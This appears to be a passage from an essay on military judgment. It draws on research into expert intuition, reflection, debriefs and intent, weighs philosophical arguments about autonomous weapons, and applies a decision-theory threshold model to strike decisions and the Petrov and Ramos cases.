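Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors like these, while Klein had spent his admiring experts such as the fire officers. They expected to disagree, but after working together for several years on their 2009 article, they agreed on most points. Both accepted Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation reminds the expert of something in memory, which provides the answer. Simon, who studied chess masters, had estimated with a colleague that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

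If intuition is recognition, there must be something to recognise and the person must have had a chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust an intuition only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough for the available cues to be a reliable guide to what will happen or what will work.
2. The person has learned those regularities through long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

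A building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs of it, so fire officers get better at judging buildings as they gain experience of fires. If public information could predict a share price, the price would already have moved, so experience of trading mostly makes traders more confident in their judgment of shares rather than more accurate.

An environment can be regular enough to learn from even when its outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but skilled bets pay off over time. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class.

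These conditions also explain the formulas' success. Clinicians forecasting violence or suicide attempts have only weak cues, and often learn the outcome late or never. A formula can pick up weak cues and use them the same way every time, though it too is often wrong. Formulas also do better at the other extreme, when a task is so predictable that people fail only because their attention wanders, as with the trains between airport terminals. A person's experience is most valuable where the cues are good but there are too few comparable cases, or the situation is too unstable, to build a formula.

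Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor known for sensing which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. This spread the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm that his hunches were right.

People can also be expert in one part of a job and not in another. A 1992 review by James Shanteau sorted professions into those where experts perform well, such as test pilots and livestock judges, and those where they perform badly, such as stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors are better with figures such as unpaid invoices than with hints of fraud. Shanteau put insurance analysts on the good list, which is hard to reconcile with the results for the 48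 underwriters unless the two jobs are quite different. It makes more sense to ask whether a person is expert at a task than whether their profession is an expert one. Davis's point that judgment belongs to a field should likewise be narrowed from fields to tasks.

Kahneman and Klein agree that asking people how sure they are doesn't show whether their judgment is reliable, because an answer comes to mind whether or not the person has any skill, and it feels much the same either way. For example, suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students tested at universities such as MIT and Harvard got this wrong, as did about 90 per cent at some less selective ones, though checking the answer takes a few seconds. Even experts can fail to apply what they know.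 When Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases an experiment needs, the experts relied on intuition and gave poor answers.

Kahneman had felt the same false confidence as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He was convinced he understood each one. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless as predictions, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

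People's confidence depends largely on whether their information fits together, even when all of it is weak. The reports that led Ramos's platoon to fire at the wrong place agreed with one another, and their agreement would feel convincing even if none of them was sound.

The two conditions can be hard to check. Kahneman and Klein give no figure for how much practice is enough, and they admit that it is sometimes difficult to tell whether an environment is regular.

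### House fires, patrols and enemy plans

Fighting house fires meets both conditions well. Fires in ordinary houses behave alike, and an officer attends hundreds of them and sees the result of an order almost at once. If the water is reaching the heart of the fire, the smoke should turn white within about a minute.

Quick feedback also limits the damage when recognition fails. One captain in Klein's study went to a fire in an apartment block of a type he knew, saw no smoke at the front, and found flames in the laundry chute in the basement. He meant to stop the fire at the second floor, but his crews reported that it had already passed there, and then that it had reached the third. Then he saw flames on the fourth-floor ceiling. Having learned within minutes that he had misjudged the fire badly, he gave up trying to contain it and called for more crews to evacuate about twenty people.

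The same officers can lack the experience to judge a different kind of fire. Klein's interviews covered a fire at an oil pumping station, where a huge tank had ruptured and caught light in midwinter, with a wind chill of minus 40 degrees Fahrenheit. The local chiefs had never dealt with a fire like it. They argued over options for two days, spent the third planning, and made progress only after calling in consultants who knew such fires and saw immediately what to do. Eight of the study's 18 deliberate comparisons of options came from this fire. Unlike overconfident experts, the chiefs knew that they didn't know what to do.

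It is harder to say how reliably soldiers on patrol judge their surroundings. Hill and Gerras argue that war seldom offers a predictable setting, repeated practice or clear feedback, and that people who make bad decisions may not survive to learn from them. A patrol involves several tasks, and some meet these conditions better than others, so this argument doesn't necessarily contradict Kahneman and Klein's comparison with poker.

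Noticing that something has changed is the most promising of them. Soldiers who walk the same street for months learn when the shops open and where the children play, so an empty street at noon is a real cue. As with the captain's hot, quiet room, the soldiers don't need to know the cause, and acting on the feeling may only delay them. Macaskill, the retired SEAL commander, makes a similar claim in Military Times, where he rates a person on the ground who understands the terrain and the people above any video feed.

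Soldiers on patrol get much poorer feedback than firefighters do. If they turn back because a road feels wrong and nothing happens, they never learn whether there was a bomb. They may well remember it as a narrow escape and trust the next hunch more. Soldiers who treat a village as hostile can also make it hostile, much as the doctor spread typhoid. Unlike a fire, the enemy watches which signs the patrol reacts to and changes them. What soldiers learn in one place may also mislead them in another. Walker and Bonnot give the example of a special operator who has fought mostly in cities and is on an Afghan mountain top for the first time.

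Soldiers' judgment is least reliable when they predict what a particular person is about to do. The soldier watching the wounded man crawl may never have faced such a case before, and firing would not show him whether he had judged correctly. His confidence, whether or not he sees a threat, is therefore very weak evidence that he is right. This is an inference from the two conditions, and a count of how often patrols read people correctly would be better evidence. Armies could improve soldiers' judgment by training them on ground where instructors have planted the signs and can tell them at once what they missed or imagined.

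Forecasting an enemy's strategy meets neither condition. The nearest evidence is Philip Tetlock's study of highly educated experts who made long-term forecasts of political and economic events. After fifteen years, their long-term political forecasts had proved no better than those of untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex, and illustrate this by asking what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls. Tetlock's result alone doesn't prove the task is impossible, since experts might also fail by learning the wrong lessons from a partly predictable world.

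An enemy's strategy is probably harder to forecast than most political events, because the enemy is trying to deceive the forecaster. A general also sees few wars, and learns whether a forecast was right only months or years later, when much else has changed. Clausewitz's coup d'oeil, the ability to grasp a military situation at a glance, is a different skill, if some commanders have it, from predicting what an enemy government will do next year.

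Success at short-term prediction can make long-term prediction more dangerous. An intelligence officer who has correctly predicted every night for a month where the enemy's guns will move deserves some trust about tomorrow night. The officer may feel just as sure about next spring's offensive, without any basis for that confidence. A formula would be little help there either, because building one requires many similar cases and stable conditions, which are both missing when predicting an enemy's offensive.

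## What do reflection and intent add?

Reflection might help an intelligence officer judge which forecasts to trust, which more experience won't do because both good and bad forecasts feel right. Intent affects what people look for in a situation and which mistakes they most want to avoid. There is less evidence on reflection and intent than on experience.

### Checking a first answer before acting

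The emergency doctor with the 70-year-old patient wondered whether the worry came from this patient or from one last month whose illness the department had missed. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues in Rotterdam tested how recent cases influence diagnosis in 2010 with 36 junior hospital doctors. The doctors read several cases along with a diagnosis, then quickly diagnosed new ones. Some of the new patients had symptoms similar to the earlier ones but a different disease. Second-year doctors did worse on these patients than on the other cases. First-year doctors did not, so a little experience may have made doctors easier to mislead.

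The doctors then went back over the look-alikes using a fixed procedure. They listed the findings that fitted their first diagnosis, those that counted against it, and those they would have expected but did not see. They did the same for other possible diagnoses, and their accuracy rose. The procedure probably helped because it made them look for evidence against their first answer. General advice to be careful does much less. In 1984 Charles Lord and colleagues found that telling people to be fair did not stop them from reading mixed evidence on the death penalty as support for their own side. Having them ask whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had pointed the other way did help.

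More thought can also make choices worse, although the best-known evidence for this has not held up. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* in which students read twelve facts about each of four imaginary cars, one of which clearly had the most good points. Some students then spent four minutes thinking about their choice, while others solved anagrams. The anagram group picked the best car much more often. The experiment was well designed, since everyone had the same facts and the same delay and there was a right answer, but the groups were small. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. Their meta-analysis suggested that the earlier positive results came from samples too small to be reliable.

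A narrower finding has replicated. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a short film of a bank robbery. Later, some of them spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while others did something else. Of those who wrote a description, 38 per cent then picked him out from eight photographs, compared with 64 per cent of the others. More than twenty laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014. Describing the face just before seeing the photographs lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points, a smaller effect than in the original but still a large one. Describing it straight after the film lowered accuracy by only about 4 points.

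Recognising a face relies on tacit knowledge, and a person who describes the face in words may end up trusting the description instead. A soldier at a checkpoint who thinks a driver is the man from the morning's briefing might therefore be less likely to judge correctly after listing the man's features. Reflection is a better check on a diagnosis, because people can name the evidence for and against it.

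Soldiers have another reason to be wary of reflection. Challans (1999), then a US Army lieutenant colonel, points out in *Theory in Practice* that reflection requires people to suspend judgment, while the Army expects them to be decisive at all times. Challans reports that a chapter on moral reasoning in a draft of the Army's leadership manual became an appendix, and that later drafts left it out.

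### Adjusting while acting

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals work, thought people could reflect on what they were doing without stopping, which he called "reflection-in-action" in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). His main example is an architecture student who cannot fit a school onto an awkward slope. Her teacher suggests imposing a geometry on the site, sketches it, and looks at how it affects the classrooms and the paths between them. He likes some of the unexpected effects and builds on them. Schön describes a loop in which a surprise makes someone doubt their understanding of the problem, so they try a new way of seeing it and watch the result.

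The captain in Klein's study went through much the same loop when switching from trying to contain the apartment-block fire to getting people out.

Michael Eraut, a British researcher on professional learning, objected in 1995 that many of Schön's examples show people who have time to think. The teacher at the drawing board, for example, can stop and think without any harm to the school. Eraut thought that people reflect less as time gets shorter, until only quick recognition remains. That seems right for the soldier with a few seconds to decide about the crawling man, but less convincing for a six-hour patrol whose leader can reconsider at every halt. Schön's evidence consists of detailed cases, which show that skilled people sometimes reflect while they work but not how much this improves their results.

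### Reviewing afterwards

The data on reviews after the event are much better. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants, counting a team as one participant in some studies. They compared performance with and without a debrief, a structured discussion of a specific event held to learn from it and not to assign blame. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes.

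Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a debrief would move an average person ahead of about 75 per cent of people who had none. The article calls this a 25 per cent improvement, but that means a rise from the 50th percentile to about the 75th, not a 25 per cent higher score.

Three studies reported effects several times larger than the rest, so Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also give the results without them.

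| Comparison | Samples | Effect, all studies | Effect without the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Team debriefs, measuring team performance | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debriefs, measuring individual performance | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Real work | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The overall benefit remains, but most of the apparent advantage of measuring whole teams disappears. Studies that relied on people's ratings found larger effects (1.07) than studies with objective measures (0.58), and many studies did not assign participants at random. A later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found an overall effect of 0.79, so the overall benefit looks solid.

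But Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted something as a debrief only if it drew on more than one source of information, such as a teammate, an observer or a video, and they excluded private reflection, including keeping a diary. A debrief therefore gives people new facts as well as time to think, and the studies cannot separate the effects of the two. If a patrol turns back on a hunch and never gets such facts, discussing the decision may only make the soldiers more confident in their explanation of it.

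Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi found in 2005 that soldiers on navigation exercises improved more when they reviewed their successes as well as their failures. An army that holds reviews only after something goes wrong will miss bad judgments that happened to turn out well.

### A person's own purpose

Intent, as one of the five parts, means a person's own purpose, not the purpose a commander passes down or what somebody else is about to do.

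The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard account of intent in *Intention* (1957). In her view, an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. The question does not apply if the person replies "I didn't know I was doing it". She imagines a man pumping water that he knows is poisoned into the tank of a house. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people inside. These are four descriptions of one action, and each gives his reason for the one before. A man who didn't know about the poison could make the same movements, but he would not be intentionally poisoning anyone.

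Anscombe also explains how a purpose differs from a belief. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. The soldier's belief that the crawling man is helpless is like the detective's notes, since it is wrong if the man can in fact fight. The soldier's purpose, such as keeping the patrol safe without killing anyone who is out of the fight, is like the shopping list, since it sets the standard for what he does.

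Intent affects how accurate an assessment needs to be, but it doesn't make the assessment more accurate. A soldier who wants to protect the wounded as well as the patrol has a reason to take another second to look at the man's hands, if there is time.

### The commander's purpose

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result. Suppose a lieutenant is ordered to seize a bridge but finds that the enemy has blown it up. If the commander's intent was to get fuel trucks across the river, the lieutenant can look for a shallow crossing and keep it open for them. If the intent was to stop the enemy from crossing, the loss of the bridge mostly achieves that, and the lieutenant should block the shallow crossing instead. The order is the same in both cases, so the lieutenant needs to know its purpose to decide what to do.

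Applying a statement of intent also takes judgment. In a study published in 2000, US Army officer Lawrence Shattuck had battalion commanders write orders that included their intent, then gave their company commanders unexpected events that the orders did not cover. The company commanders did what their superior would have wanted only about a third of the time. Even when a statement of intent is clear, subordinates can need months of working with their commander to understand it.

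Machines can now work toward a purpose that a commander states, but this leaves open whether they have purposes of their own. Davidovic describes how a commander might tell an AI agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent would then set its own smaller goals, such as watching the area and planning how to intercept aircraft, and reorder them when a new radar track appeared. In January 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for systems that can direct groups of autonomous vehicles from similar plain-language statements.

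### Other people's intentions

Deciding whether the figure in the window that Ramos describes is a threat requires judging the figure's purpose, which depends on the observer's knowledge and experience. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins would class an error here as an empirical mistake, like mistaking a camera for a gun. They distinguish this from a moral mistake, which is reaching the wrong answer despite having all the facts, and a practical mistake, such as reacting a moment too late.

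Recognising an object is easier than judging what someone intends. In a video-game experiment that Joshua Correll and colleagues published in 2007, police officers were faster and more accurate than civilians at telling men with guns from men holding things like phones, so training or experience seems to help. But when Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the research on lie detection in 2006, they found that people could tell lies from truth 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. Professionals such as police officers did no better than students. Most of those lies were told in laboratories with little at stake, so the comparison with a battlefield is loose. Still, the findings suggest that a soldier who reliably recognises a rifle should be much less sure what the person holding it intends to do.

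### Does it matter why someone kills?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, imagine a man who hates a neighbouring people and longs to kill them. When their country invades his, he joins the army and kills many of them, without ever breaking the rules of war. Most people feel that something is wrong with what he does, even though every target is legitimate. The three philosophers use cases like this to support an argument about machines:

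1. Killing in war is fully right only if the one who kills does so for the right reasons, such as defending people from attack.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that machines do not have.
3. So an autonomous weapon never kills for the right reasons, even if it picks exactly the targets a good soldier would pick.

They conclude that there is always a serious moral reason against letting a machine choose whom to kill, though a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it. They accept the odd consequence that this objection applies to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary landmine, because only the first chooses its victims. They would weigh the objection against the civilians spared.

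Skerker and colleagues trace the first premise to Augustine and Aquinas, who cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his conduct. Many soldiers take the opposite view. Walter Ulmer, a retired Army general, told Challans that he did not care why soldiers act ethically as long as they do.

Someone under attack has even more reason to agree with Ulmer. The wounded man crawling towards the rifle wants to live, and if the soldier fires, his motives make no difference to the man. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) illustrates the objection with made-up numbers. A soldier with sound moral judgment attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads what he sees, while a machine with no understanding of moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. In a hundred attacks, the machine would make fifteen fewer of these mistakes.

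Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, adds that real soldiers do not always have good reasons. Young would rather send a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2015 article, concede that the argument "cuts both ways".

One possible reply is that people can be wronged without noticing. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) discusses a drone with a switch that lets its operator hand the decision to the machine. Only the operator would know whether a person or the machine had decided to kill, but a peeping Tom who is never caught still violates his victim's privacy. That is true, but the reply assumes that being killed by a machine is a separate wrong, which is the point in dispute.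 The peeping Tom's victim would object on finding out, whereas the wounded man might well ask for the machine if he heard the two error rates.

Skerker and colleagues have a better reply, which depends on what soldiers can do rather than on their motives. They argue that soldiers in war give up their usual right not to be attacked, but only in relation to enemies who can understand what taking a life means and hold back because of it. A soldier who kills out of hatred still has that ability. A machine doesn't, so it has no permission to kill, and an officer who sends one wrongs the people it attacks. Similarly, a client who shows an accountant private papers has not agreed to let the accountant pass them to another firm.

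This avoids the problem of bad motives, but nobody has signed the agreement, so the argument depends on what soldiers would agree to. According to the philosophers, soldiers accept being targets because the rules let both armies do their work while limiting suffering. Soldiers who accept those terms might prefer an enemy machine that reliably spares the wounded to a human enemy who could show mercy but seldom does. One of the three philosophers admits to feeling no worse about being killed by a robot than by a terrorist.

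The argument from right reasons therefore doesn't show that the wounded man is safer with a human. At most it gives a reason to prefer the soldier when the soldier and the machine are about equally accurate. But reasons also matter to the person attacked because they affect what happens when orders change, which fixed error rates don't account for. A soldier who holds fire because the man is helpless may still hold fire when a superior orders otherwise. Challans makes a similar point against relying on authority, which can impose bad conduct as easily as good. Arendt saw people exchange one set of standards for another in this way. A machine that merely complies with its settings will also comply with new ones. Engineers can build refusals into it, but whoever controls the software may be able to remove them.

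### Why both parts are hard to measure

Researchers can count the cases an expert has handled and check how many of the expert's answers were right, but they have no comparable measure of reflection. Someone who thinks again and keeps their first answer looks the same from outside as someone who never thought again. The time people spend reflecting is a poor substitute. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found no significant link between the length of debriefs and their benefit in the 17 samples that reported length. Asking people to describe their thinking as they go may also change that thinking, as it did for the witnesses who described the robber.

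Intent is even harder to establish, because the same conduct fits different purposes. The hateful soldier's record in battle would be identical to a decent soldier's. Purves and colleagues note that some writers cite this difficulty as one reason the law of armed conflict omits the old requirement that a state go to war with the right intention. People's own reports are not much help either. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

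Experiments can test part of what reflection and intent add. In Mamede's study, doctors started from a misleading impression, so the researchers could see whether reflection corrected it. An army could test intent similarly by sending platoons to the same blown-up bridge, half with orders to get trucks across and half with orders to stop the enemy. If all the platoons did the same thing, they were not using the purpose in their orders. The exercise would not show what purposes the soldiers would bring to a real fight.

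## Do the five parts add up to a definition?

Reflection and intent may be hard to measure, but a definition can include things that nobody can measure, as long as it picks out the right cases. For instance, "a closed figure with three straight sides" defines a triangle because every triangle fits that description and nothing else does. The five-part list would define judgment in the same way if every judgment involved knowledge, experience, reflection, intent and instinct, and if anything that involved all five were a judgment. A definition should probably also say how the parts fit together, since three straight lines make a triangle only if they join up.

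### Does every judgment need all five parts?

Every judgment needs some knowledge, because a person who knows nothing about a case can only guess. Experience is less clearly necessary. A doctor in their first week can examine a patient, read up on the symptoms and reach a sound conclusion about an illness they have never seen. In Mamede's experiment, first-year doctors even avoided an error that second-year doctors made.

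People can also judge without reflection. The captain who ordered his crew out of the burning house acted on a feeling that something was wrong, and few people would deny that he showed judgment. An appeal judge may reflect on a ruling for three months without ever having a hunch. One could reply that the judge must still see that the facts fit a legal concept and that, by Kant's regress argument, no rule can supply that step. If seeing the fit counts as instinct, every judgment involves instinct, but the word then covers much more than gut reactions.

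Judgment doesn't always require intent either. A retired surgeon who reads about an operation in the newspaper and concludes that the patient didn't need it has made a judgment without trying to achieve anything. Intent becomes necessary when someone has to decide, because a person with no purpose has no reason to prefer one option to another.

The list works better as a description of an ability that people build up over years. A surgeon who had never operated, or who never reconsidered a first impression, would not have good surgical judgment. But this shows only that good judgment usually depends on the five parts. They need not be part of its definition, just as strong lungs are not part of the definition of running even though good runners depend on them.

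### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer, was on duty at the command centre of the Soviet satellite early-warning system. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov was supposed to pass such a warning up the chain of command. He reported a false alarm instead, and no missiles arrived. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings.

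All five parts appear in his account of that night. He knew that the system was new and had faults, and he had learned to expect a first strike of hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. He had experience with the equipment, though nobody had experience of a real nuclear attack. He later told the Washington Post that he had a funny feeling in his gut. He reflected for the few minutes he had, and noticed that the ground radars had not picked anything up. He also did not want to start a world war by mistake.

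Petrov called his decision a 50-50 guess at best, so the five parts may not explain why he got the right answer. His argument about the number of missiles was good but not conclusive, because a small first salvo might have been meant to cripple the Soviet command before the main attack. Like the captain in the burning house, he could tell that something did not fit but did not know the cause.

### Ramos's firefight

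Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, Ramos's platoon fired at the wrong place, leaving two Rangers wounded. The Rangers had already taken several casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge.

The five parts seem to have been present here too. Ramos had matching reports from radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team, with decades of doctrine behind them. Ramos trusted the snipers and machine-gunners, who were elite soldiers. The purpose was to protect the platoon from an enemy who seemed to be closing in. Having more than one report also gave Ramos at least a simple check on a first impression. The judgment was still wrong, so having all five parts does not guarantee a correct one.

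The mistake alone does not show that Ramos reflected too little. If a bad result were enough to prove that a part was missing, no case could count against the list. Clausewitz had the same problem when he defined coup d'oeil, the commander's rapid insight, by its success. A defender of the list would need evidence from before the shooting that Ramos skipped a step, such as an obvious question that nobody asked. The five parts may still be enough for a judgment, if not for a correct one, but then the list could not be used to tell good judgments from bad.

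We should also be careful about judging either man by what happened. The Strategy Bridge's *A Strategist's Cast of Characters* describes outcome bias, the habit of judging a past decision by how desirable its result was instead of how good the decision was. At the time, Ramos had more evidence that the enemy was there than Petrov had that the alarm was false. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who sees a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or just been unlucky, and we cannot tell which from one battle. As with Davis's weather forecasters, we would need a record of many judgments, and Petrov faced only one such alarm.

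### How do the parts combine?

The most useful difference between the two cases is how each officer combined the evidence. Petrov had five missile reports, but they all came from one system, so a single fault could explain all five. He looked for separate confirmation from the ground radars and did not get it. Ramos had three sources, which looks like much stronger evidence, but the snipers and the machine-gun team may have been watching the same movement. If they had heard that the enemy was closing in, they would also have expected to see enemy fighters.

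Suppose, for example, that each of three sources is wrong one time in five. All three will be wrong together once in 125 times if their errors are independent, but one time in five if the second and third merely repeat the first's mistakes. The reports would sound the same to an officer hearing them by radio in both cases.

The five-part list doesn't help a person decide what to do when instinct and reflection disagree, or how much experience it takes to outweigh a new piece of knowledge. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, a regular environment and practice with good feedback, are a partial guide to when to trust instinct, but someone still has to judge whether the conditions hold in a given case.

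One could add a sixth part, the ability to combine the other five correctly for the situation. But that ability is what we wanted to define, so the definition would become circular. A fixed rule for combining the parts would not work either if McDowell is right that no set of rules can capture what a person of good judgment knows. So a longer list probably would not close the gap.

### Likierman's six elements

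Likierman (2020) gives a longer list of six elements in *The Elements of Good Judgment*, but the definition behind it at least mentions combining knowledge and experience with personal qualities. *Six components that contribute to good judgment* (2023) summarises the six elements as practical advice.

| Likierman's element | The advice | Nearest of the five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Listen attentively and read critically | Knowledge |
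| Trust | Seek diverse views from colleagues and advisers, not validation | None, though it helps reflection |
| Experience | Make it relevant but not narrow | Experience |
| Detachment | Identify and challenge biases, and understand other viewpoints | Reflection |
| Options | Question the solutions on offer and debate all of them | None |
| Delivery | Consider whether the plan is feasible and how to reduce its risks | None; it concerns the decision |

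The two lists share knowledge, experience and reflection. Likierman doesn't list instinct or intent separately, perhaps because the article is for executives, who usually have time to think and know what their company wants. The most valuable addition is options, because someone with all five parts could still choose the best of three bad plans. Likierman observes that people with good judgment are good at expanding the range of choices. Trust is also a useful addition, because an executive who consults three advisers with the same background has much the same problem as an officer with three reports of one movement.

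Likierman's six elements don't define judgment any better than the five parts do. One element is having advisers to trust, but a person alone on a mountain can judge the weather without them. The list also describes *good* judgment, so it starts from an idea of what judgment is.

Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, needed a list for a narrower purpose, to train commanders who will use autonomous weapons. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) reports that they chose understanding, appreciation, choice and reasoning. They count knowing what the weapon can and cannot do as part of understanding. The list leaves out experience and instinct. So writers seem to choose the parts to suit the people they are training, which is sensible for a syllabus but suggests that none of the lists is the definition of judgment.

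### Judgment as deciding what outcomes are worth

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay define judgment as specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each possible outcome would be, rather than as a list of parts. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020) divides decision-making into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the data available, so it includes recognising what is in a photograph as well as forecasting. Their shorter version of the argument in The National Interest, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether avoiding a soaking is worth the trouble.

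The definition comes from economics. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) point out that standard decision theory takes payoffs as known, and ask how a person comes to know them. They answer that people do so through judgment, which they model as a process that takes time and assume only humans can carry out. In one of their examples, software gives a mass in a patient's liver a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant, but a doctor still has to work out how bad a needless biopsy would be compared with a missed cancer.

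In the simplest version of the model, the decision-maker loses the knowledge gained by judging as soon as the decision is made, so experience plays no part. Agrawal and colleagues cover experience in a separate version. Recognising a tumour counts as prediction in the model, though Brown or Aristotle would call it a matter of judgment. Knowledge, experience and trained instinct all help people predict, so most of the five-part list moves out of judgment and only intent clearly remains. Judgment in this model is therefore nearly all intent, the part with the weakest support in other definitions.

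### The threshold for a strike

The definition makes it possible to calculate how sure a commander needs to be. Suppose a commander must decide whether to strike a figure who is either a real target or a civilian. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real. Hitting a real target is worth *B*, hitting a civilian costs *C*, and holding fire is worth nothing either way. The average payoff of striking is then *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and striking is better than holding fire only if this is more than zero:

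1. *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0
2. *pB* + *pC* > *C*
3. *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

This is a special case of the choice between a safe and a risky action in Agrawal and colleagues' model. The right-hand side of the last line is the threshold, and it depends only on the values of the outcomes. Suppose one commander thinks hitting a civilian is 9 times as bad as hitting a real target is good, while another thinks it is 99 times as bad. Both get the same prediction, *p* = 0.93.

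| | *B* | *C* | Threshold | Average payoff of striking at *p* = 0.93 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First commander | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.93 − 0.63 = +0.30 | Strike |
| Second commander | 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.93 − 6.93 = −6.00 | Hold fire |

The numbers are illustrative, and no army publishes its value for *C*. But the example shows that two people can agree on every fact, including how uncertain the facts are, and still reach opposite conclusions. If the first commander strikes whenever *p* is exactly 0.90, one in ten of those strikes will hit a civilian. A better sensor would sometimes end the disagreement, since both commanders would strike at 0.995 and both would hold fire at 0.50.

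The calculation assumes that holding fire does no harm, which is often false. If letting a real target go would do harm *D*, because the fighter will attack a convoy the next day, the threshold falls to *C*/(*B* + *C* + *D*). With *B* = 1, *C* = 9 and *D* = 10, it is 0.45, so the commander should sometimes strike a person who is more likely than not to be a civilian. Many people will find that appalling, and can conclude either that 9 was too low for *C* or that nobody should trade civilian lives against military gains in this way at all. McDowell's good soldier stops counting the military value of killing once he sees that a man is helpless, which is different from setting *C* very high. An unlimited *C* would raise the threshold to 1, and since nobody is ever completely certain, the soldier could never fire at anyone.

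Petrov's decision is easier to defend with this calculation than with the five parts. Even if the warning had a 50 per cent chance of being real, wrongly reporting an attack might have started a nuclear war. At those odds, reporting an attack makes sense only if *B* and *D* together are greater than *C*. A Soviet general who cared most about striking back before the missiles landed might have put *D* very high and wanted the report.

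Commanders set something like a threshold before a fight. An opinion column in Blaze Media, *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*, describes the three settings the US military uses. Under "weapons hold", troops may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Goldfarb and Lindsay would call choosing the setting a judgment made in advance. They think judging in advance works when a commander can state precisely which conditions call for which action, and that more complicated situations need a fresh judgment each time.

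### Who decides what *p* is the probability of?

The threshold needs a list of possible outcomes, a list of options and a number for *p*. Critics can fairly object that producing these also takes judgment and is often the hardest part. The commanders in the table considered that the figure might be a real target or a civilian, but not that it might be one of their own soldiers. They also never considered sending someone for a closer look. The title of Ramos's article suggests that the Rangers shot at their own side. If so, no value placed on a civilian's life would have prevented the mistake, because the possibility they missed was another Ranger.

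Petrov's case is even harder to fit into the definition. He spent those minutes deciding whether to believe the machine, not working out how bad a nuclear war would be, since everyone in the building knew that. Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, treats this as the central challenge of using AI in command. He argues that a system's reliability and past performance are not enough to settle whether to trust it, and that commanders should also ask whether the system fits the conditions they are operating in. An early-warning satellite might pass every test without ever having been exposed to sunlight at that angle.

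Goldfarb and Lindsay can reply that they already give people much of this work. In the 2020 essay, humans determine which data to collect, which predictions to make and which decisions to take, and soldiers at the front have to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable. The shorter article adds that judgment determines what to predict. So they did not overlook the problem, but including this work stretches their definition. Choosing what to predict can count as a question of value, since it depends on what matters to the person choosing, but checking whether a satellite is working is a question of fact.

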